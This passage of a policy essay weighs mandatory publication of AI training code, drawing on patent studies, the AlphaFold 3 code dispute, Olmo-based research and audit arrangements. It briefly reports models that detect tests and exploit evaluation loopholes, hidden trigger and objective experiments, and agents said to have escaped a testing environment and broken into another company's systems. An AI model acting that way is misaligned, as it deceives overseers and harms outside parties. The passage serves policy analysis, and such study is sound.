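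Kim (2019), in *Mandatory corporate patent disclosures and innovation*, found that disclosure encouraged companies to innovate by letting them read rivals' patents, but also discouraged them by revealing their own business plans. Companies with the most to lose reworded their patents to hide commercially useful clues. IESE Insight's *When patent disclosure attracts the wrong crowd* describes a study of 1,916 companies in which those most affected by the disclosure law attracted more short-term investors, who bought shares before publication and sold them afterward.

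All of these companies had applied for patents, so they had already agreed to reveal their inventions in exchange for the right to stop others from using them, generally for 20 years from the filing date. The law mostly changed when they had to reveal them. Companies that preferred secrecy could choose not to apply. A training-code mandate would take away that choice and offer no similar right in return. Developers would still own the copyright in their code, which would prevent rivals from copying it line by line but not from using the method. If the rule also required an open-source licence, rivals could copy the code too.

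The patent studies are more useful on timing, and they suggest that even a modest reduction in secrecy can spread knowledge and prevent wasted work. But in AI an 18-month delay would far outlast the usual lead of a few months, so publication would harm developers much less, and rivals would learn mostly about old methods.

### AlphaFold 3 and the limits of a journal's power

Scientific journals also have release rules. *Nature* requires authors to make their code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications", as quoted in the GGR Newsletter, a student publication. But in May 2024 it published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3 without the code. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and other molecules, which could help companies find new drugs. DeepMind had released the code for AlphaFold 2.

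Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reports that one of the paper's reviewers, Roland Dunbrack, repeatedly asked for the code and never got it. Readers received pseudocode (an outline of the algorithms that a computer can't run) and a website that allowed ten predictions a day and restricted the molecules they could test. Dunbrack and other scientists protested in a letter that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. More than 1,000 scientists signed it, according to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet.

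*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the policy allowed exceptions and that the journal considered factors such as biosecurity. An opinion piece in Undark pointed out that DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as its reason. The commercial motive was clearer. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, was using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs, and DeepMind said the website balanced researchers' access against commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news report excerpted by Human Progress.

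One reasonable argument for leniency, made by a commenter on Retraction Watch's article, is that it is better for companies to publish big advances with restrictions than to keep them secret. The Undark piece answered that DeepMind could have posted a preprint, or just a blog post, until it was ready to share everything needed to reproduce the results. Either would have informed other scientists without *Nature* bending its rule. But if DeepMind could get most of the attention it wanted from a blog post, *Nature* had little to bargain with, because V in the condition for staying in a market was only the extra prestige of a famous journal.

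Soon after the protest, DeepMind changed its mind anyway and promised to release the code within six months. It did so on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the program for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights. According to Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, they had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval. The release contained inference code, so scientists could run the model themselves but still couldn't see the code that had trained it. Drug companies competing with Isomorphic gained no right to use the model.

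Other groups had meanwhile begun to build their own versions. Researchers at MIT released an open model called Boltz-1 later that November and reported that it was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3. OpenFold3 followed in October 2025. Woody Sherman, who chairs the executive committee behind it, founded a drug company, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. Companies that couldn't use DeepMind's model had a good reason to help build a substitute, so secrecy gave DeepMind a lead of perhaps six months over an open rival.

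The episode shows that a release rule can fail even if nobody leaves. *Nature* waived its written policy for a paper it badly wanted. ARC Prize, by contrast, refused to pay its top-scoring team in 2024 because the team wouldn't publish. Unlike a journal, a government could threaten a developer's revenue, but if it hoped to attract a leading developer, it would face similar pressure to grant an exception.

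DeepMind's reversal is weaker evidence. The company responded to scientists' criticism because it wanted them to use and trust its model, and even then it made only a limited release without training code. A developer that sells chatbots to businesses has less reason to worry about a critical letter from scientists.

### Why the accounting and patent results differ

Compulsory accounts made companies less likely to innovate, while earlier patent publication raised research spending in the estimate by Hegde and colleagues. The rules differed in several ways that also matter for training code:

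| | Accounts | Patent applications | Training code under a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rivals learn | Where the profits are | How an invention works | How to train the model |
| Protection in return | None | Exclusive rights, if granted | Copyright in the code at most |
| Legal way to avoid it | Stay small | Don't apply, or give up foreign patents | Leave the market |
| Whose disclosure changed | Mostly smaller companies' | Applicants of all sizes | Leading developers' |

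The estimates conflict partly because they count different companies' research. In both fields, disclosure discouraged companies from innovating when they had to reveal more, but encouraged them when it let them read more about others' work. Breuer and colleagues note the same split in two studies of EDGAR, the US website for company filings. One found that companies cut their own research spending and patenting after their filings went online, and the other found that total patents in their industries rose.

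The rest of the conflict probably comes from differences in what companies revealed and how well the law protected them. A patent gives rivals technical ideas to build on, but its owner can still stop them from copying the invention. Published accounts mainly help rivals decide which markets to enter, and they give the company no legal protection. Published training code would reveal technical detail, as a patent does, but its developer would have weak protection, as with accounts. Requiring its publication would therefore probably help rivals more than the patent or accounting rules did, and also harm the developer more. Neither set of studies can show which effect would be larger.

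Both studies suggest that smaller companies suffer most, which counts against the claim that a mandate would drive out the strongest developers first. Valentine's result is more relevant because the largest companies in that study did have to reveal their own inventions sooner and still didn't cut their research. But a big industrial company may have thousands of patents and can expose a few without much harm. An AI developer that depends on one training pipeline is in some ways more like the small German company with a single profitable niche, even if its revenue is large.

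These studies measured how much research companies did, not whether they left the country. Most of the losses they found were projects that companies scaled back or never started while staying in business. A government that tracked only departures would miss these losses.

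## What outsiders learn from published training code and data

A release rule might be worthwhile even if it prevented some research, as long as people learned enough from the published material. Researchers have experimented on fully open models for several years, so there is direct evidence of what they can learn. Several of the most informative studies used Olmo, though each relied on different parts of its pipeline.

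### Adding invented facts to a training run

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues studied how a model learns a fact. Olmo's training data might already have included any real fact they chose, so they had GPT-4 write passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed Olmo's original pretraining run from copies the Allen Institute had saved partway through, replacing a little of the original text with their own passages every 100 training steps.

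Olmo saw some passages ten times in the same words, some ten times in different words and some only once. The team then tracked the probability that the model gave to the correct endings of 1,800 test sentences. Some of these repeated a sentence from a passage, some reworded one, and some required the model to combine several. The share of the improvement that the model kept after t more steps was

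R(t) = (score after t steps − score before the passage) / (peak score − score before the passage),

where the score is the logarithm of the probability. R starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the model has lost everything it gained.

The score jumped each time the model saw a passage, then fell again. R fell by about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The model usually forgot passages faster when they were repeated word for word, which helps explain why developers remove duplicates from their data. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each passage than one with 1 billion. But a copy that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens learned new facts no better than one that had trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues infer that a model may never learn a rare fact, however long it trains, if it forgets each mention before the next one.

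The researchers say they chose Olmo because the Allen Institute had published its intermediate checkpoints, the order of its training data and its optimizer states (running averages that the training program uses to adjust the weights). With only the final weights, they could have fine-tuned the facts into a finished model, but they couldn't have watched it learn them during pretraining. With only the data, they would have had to pay for the pretraining themselves. An inspector with enough chips and confidential access to the same files could have done the experiment, but other scientists couldn't have repeated it. A rule that covered only training code would not have been enough, because the code doesn't include the checkpoints.

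### Tracing an answer to the training data

Tracing a model's words to possible sources requires much less. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds stretches of an Olmo response that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows up to ten documents for each. The data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, too much to scan for every response. The tool therefore uses an index that sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, as a dictionary sorts words, so it can go straight to a phrase. Tracing a response of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

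For example, when Olmo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found documents containing the same words. A user could open one, see which website it came from and decide whether to believe it. The tool also traced a step in Olmo's solution to a math competition problem to an identical calculation in its post-training data.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not prove that a document caused the answer, because the model may have learned the same thing elsewhere. The tool also struggles with altered text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, the tool did 30 to 45 points worse than a competing method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source.

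This kind of tracing needs only the training data, not the weights, since anyone can get responses through a chatbot's ordinary interface. Any company that holds its own full training set could run the tool itself and show users short extracts without publishing the data. Users would have to trust that the company had indexed everything, though an inspector could check this in confidence. A closed developer could therefore offer most of this benefit without revealing its training code, although the extracts might attract copyright lawsuits.

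### Finding test questions in the training data

Developers advertise their models' benchmark scores, which mean less if the models trained on the questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1 percent sample of its pretraining data. They used a model to convert each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then found the texts closest to each benchmark question. For two programming benchmarks, another model judged whether learning to solve a matched training problem would be enough to solve the test problem. Converting the text took two days on eight H100 chips, which would cost less than $800 at the $2 per chip-hour assumed for Olmo 3.

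At least 49.5 percent of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had reported its score on that benchmark and has since corrected the error. The search also found equivalent problems for 76 percent of the questions in CodeForces and all of those in MBPP, the two programming benchmarks. Developers' usual filters remove few of these equivalent problems because they look for matching strings of text. None of the published filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5 percent of them.

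To find out how much this matters, they fine-tuned one Olmo and two Qwen models on 10,000 examples each. In one version of the training set, 500 of the examples were reworded questions from half of a reasoning benchmark called MuSR. Models trained on this version finished 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the benchmark, which they had not seen, than models trained without the reworded questions. Part of Olmo's difference arose because the model trained without those questions got worse during training.

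Finding a benchmark question in the training data doesn't prove that it raised the final score, because models can forget what they were trained on earlier. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that the effect of benchmark questions inserted partway through Olmo's pretraining faded as training continued. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) found that questions repeated four times during pretraining raised a small model's score by about one percentage point, while questions repeated 144 times raised it by 19. The ZebraLogic puzzles were probably a bigger problem than similar duplicates in pretraining data would have been, because reinforcement learning comes near the end of training and leaves the model little time to forget.

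With the weights alone, an outsider can sometimes get a model to recite a test question from its training data, but this is unlikely to reveal reworded questions. An outsider with the data can search it for both, and needs the weights only to measure the effect on scores. An inspector could also run the search in confidence and publish only the percentages of test questions found, which would reveal almost none of the developer's secrets.

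Still, the ZebraLogic case is a good argument for publication. The Olmo team had filtered its own data but missed half a benchmark. Outsiders found the mistake because they could search however they liked. An official inspector with a fixed list of checks might have used the same inadequate filters.

Publishing also lets outsiders find mistakes like this one, so a developer might prefer secrecy even if no rival could copy anything. Spiesberger and colleagues worry that readers will assume Olmo is unusually contaminated, which would create "a perverse incentive against transparency". This embarrassment reduces B, the benefit of publishing, in the earlier condition for staying in a market, V + B > C. A rule that covered every developer would reduce the problem, since readers could see whether other models were any less contaminated.

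### The Open Source Initiative's argument

The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (16 September 2026) makes the general case for publication. It starts from the four open-source freedoms to use, study, modify and share software without asking permission. Open weights let people run and adapt a model, but not fully study or modify it. Someone who wants to know why a model gave a certain answer, or whether to trust it, can learn something from the weights but also needs the training code and either the data or a detailed account of it. The post argues that this matters more as AI spreads into everyday life and causes more security incidents.

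The post's example is the Olmo experiment with invented facts, which it says was possible only because Olmo is open source. The post is right about the limits of open weights, but a developer could release everything on its list and such a study could still be impossible, because the list doesn't mention intermediate checkpoints and a detailed account of the data would not let anyone resume the original training run.

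The argument has become stronger as tests of finished models have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the data and rewards used to train it are among the few other things to examine. That is a good reason to let independent reviewers see the training pipeline, but not necessarily to publish it.

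### What code alone leaves out

Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, doubts that readers could work out from training code how a model will behave, although most proposals to publish the code assume they could. Someone who sees only the code could judge a program fair even though it learns discrimination from its data. They could also judge it unfair when it is correcting a bias, because developers sometimes have to use a sensitive characteristic such as race to make a model equally accurate for everyone.

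Even someone with the code, the settings and the data may not be able to tell what happened in a particular run. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a small Qwen model a hidden behavior: answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Three runs had identical settings and differed only in their random numbers. Nautiyal tested each finished model on 20 prompts containing "frobnitz", and the three models produced "QZXBT" 100, 70 and 40 percent of the time. The exact figures are uncertain with so few prompts, but chance in the testing is very unlikely to explain the difference between 40 and 100 percent.

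In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts, so an early accident can change what it learns later. A record of those attempts would show what the model learned from. Nautiyal's logs contained only hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the attempts, so the study had to analyse new ones instead. A single researcher did the work on one small model, but the problem would apply to any developer that published its reinforcement learning code without a record of the attempts.

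Outsiders could learn more by training the model again, if they could afford it. Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced the cost of each experiment by running ten in a single training run. They retrained an Olmo 2 model of 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens and changed only 1.8 percent of the data. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies and got similar results. One of these tested an attack in which a hidden trigger phrase makes the model reveal its prompt.

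This run took about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations by the rule of thumb used earlier. At the price and efficiency of Olmo 3's pretraining, it would have cost roughly $4,000, which a university can afford. The largest Olmo 3 model took about 600 times as much computation, and Grok 4 took more than 250,000 times as much, by Epoch AI's estimate. Academics can therefore use small models to test ideas about training, but they can't rerun a leading developer's code to check whether it produces the model the developer sells.

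Someone would therefore have to check that the published code was the code the developer used. The easiest check is probably to rerun a short stretch of training between two saved checkpoints and compare the results, allowing for small differences between chips. The inspector would need both checkpoints and the data for that stretch. The developer could also file hashes of its code and data with a regulator during training. These would show whether the developer had later replaced a file, although Nautiyal found that hashes are useless for studying what a model learned.

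Proving that the developer has published everything is harder. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that an outsider can test whether a model trained on a disclosed text by checking whether the model predicts that text better than similar text it wasn't trained on. But data that a company left out is very difficult to find without knowing what to look for.

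### Three gaps between disclosure and accountability

Shen and colleagues give three reasons why laws about training data may achieve little. All three also apply to training code.

A law has what is called a specification gap when the information it requires doesn't serve the law's purpose. Suppose a woman wants to know whether a company trained its model on her medical history. She can't find out from a summary that lists personal information among the training data. She needs a membership query, which lets her submit a document and learn whether it was in the training set, but no current law requires developers to offer one. Publishing training code wouldn't help her either, since the code doesn't contain the data.

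The enforcement gap arises when nobody checks what companies disclose. American food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI "nutrition facts", are a discouraging example. In 1994 regulators found that 48 percent of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, but the agencies later stopped checking random samples. California's AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it. Companies also have a reason to stay vague, because a copyright lawsuit could cost far more than the penalty for saying too little.

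Training code might be somewhat easier to police, because rivals would have a reason to check it. US law lets companies sue competitors over misleading labels, as the juice maker POM Wonderful did with Coca-Cola. A rival that spent millions running published code and got a much worse model than expected would have a similar motive to complain. But it would struggle to prove that the developer had cheated, and very few companies could afford to try.

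The third gap, which Shen and colleagues call the outcome or impact gap, arises when accurate information doesn't improve anyone's behavior. After American law required labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be punished for mentioning it unnecessarily than for leaving it out. That left people with sesame allergies fewer foods they could safely choose. An AI developer could similarly protect itself by stating that its data may contain every kind of sensitive material, which wouldn't help anyone else.

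Most customers will never read training code, so any benefit to them depends on researchers, journalists and campaigners who can. This worked with the ZebraLogic error, which outsiders found and the Allen Institute fixed. But the Allen Institute wants people to examine its models, and a company that published only because the law forced it to might ignore faults that outsiders report.

### Help for people who would misuse it

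Publication could also harm people unconnected to the developer, because a recipe for a leading model might help a hostile government or criminal group train its own version without safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also report that groups associated with governments use AI in cyberattacks. This evidence is about finished models, so it explains why someone might want a dangerous model but not how much a published recipe would help them make one.

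The usual reply is that computing power remains a barrier. This is convincing for pretraining, which most criminals could not afford, though a wealthy government could.

This argument is much less convincing for post-training, where people can start from weights that someone else paid to train. Making a large model dangerous would presumably cost far more than the $30 or so behind TinyZero, but post-training code from a leading developer could still give a small group methods it could afford to use. People could also use a published filter for removing dangerous text to work out what to put back.

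Some of this risk exists already, since anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. A release rule would add to the risk mainly by applying to closed developers with stronger models. The added risk would be greatest for new post-training methods and reward designs, which are also among the things rivals would most like to copy. Exempting those methods and designs would reduce both problems, but it would hide the part of training that most shapes how a model behaves.

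### Narrower ways to hold developers to account

A government could adopt a weaker rule than immediate publication to everyone. The last column of the table gives a rough judgment of how much each alternative would reduce C, a developer's loss when rivals learn from what it reveals.

| Approach | Accountability it provides | Reduction in C |
|---|---|---|
| Data documentation only | The public learns the broad sources of the data but can't check much | Nearly all |
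| Confidential access for auditors or officials | Experts can check specific claims, and the public sees their findings | Most, unless someone leaks |
| Annual independent audits | Regular checks of whatever the law tells auditors to examine | Most, unless someone leaks |
| Publication after a delay | Anyone can study the pipeline, but too late to prevent early harm | Most, if the methods are out of date by then |

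California and the EU have chosen documentation as the way to inform the public, but developers have shown that it can contain very little. It would be considerably more useful with membership queries, which would let people check whether their own work or a particular test question was in the training data. Shen and colleagues caution that such a service would be costly and might reveal something about a developer's pipeline. However, a yes or no about one document would help a rival far less than the training code would.

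Confidential access can give auditors more than publication would, because it can include material that no developer would post online. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors see incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and records of how a company used its computing power. For the most demanding audits, it adds the weights and the ability to modify the model. It also warns that this access creates a risk of leaks, theft and sabotage. Yoo notes that the US government might owe a developer compensation under the *Monsanto* ruling if officials passed on the developer's trade secrets.

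*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an exercise in which separate teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. This suggests that confidential access to training data can be valuable, though the successful team also had the weights, so the comparison can't show how much the data alone helped.

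Their own experiments suggest that auditors need different kinds of access for different tasks. For estimating whether small models treated two groups differently, more queries and computing power helped more than seeing the model's internal workings. For catching a developer that reported false outputs, seeing the internal workings was decisive. For detecting lies by four large language models, the internal activity of a single layer provided most of the benefit. None of these experiments gave auditors the training code, so the results don't show how much it would add.

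In practice, developers have kept tight control over outside investigators. After OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, they could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Even auditors who have seen the training code provide little accountability if they can't publish unwelcome findings.

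The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome outside evaluators working inside their companies, and some researchers are trying to get better terms for this access. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) covers a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that sets conditions for the arrangement. Government inspectors would not have to negotiate for access in the same way, but they may face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the US government's AI safety center, a supposedly independent division of the Commerce Department, were informally answering to a White House office.

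Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026. Developers would accept this much more readily than publication, since their rivals would learn little. A required annual audit is also harder to evade than one that depends on an invitation the company can withdraw. The audits' value will depend on the auditors' access and independence. An audit that only checked whether a company had followed its own written procedures might never examine the training code.

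Of these approaches, only delayed publication would eventually give independent researchers the code to experiment with. In the earlier example of a developer that earned $150 million for each month of its lead, immediate publication eliminated a $300 million profit. A one-year delay would preserve that profit, because the lead would be over by then.

The developer might still lose something if its newer models relied on the same methods. The delay would also be too long for someone investigating a model that is causing harm now. A regulator could reduce that problem by requiring developers to deposit the code, data and logs confidentially on the day of release. Inspectors could examine them immediately and, a year later, confirm that the published code matched the deposit.
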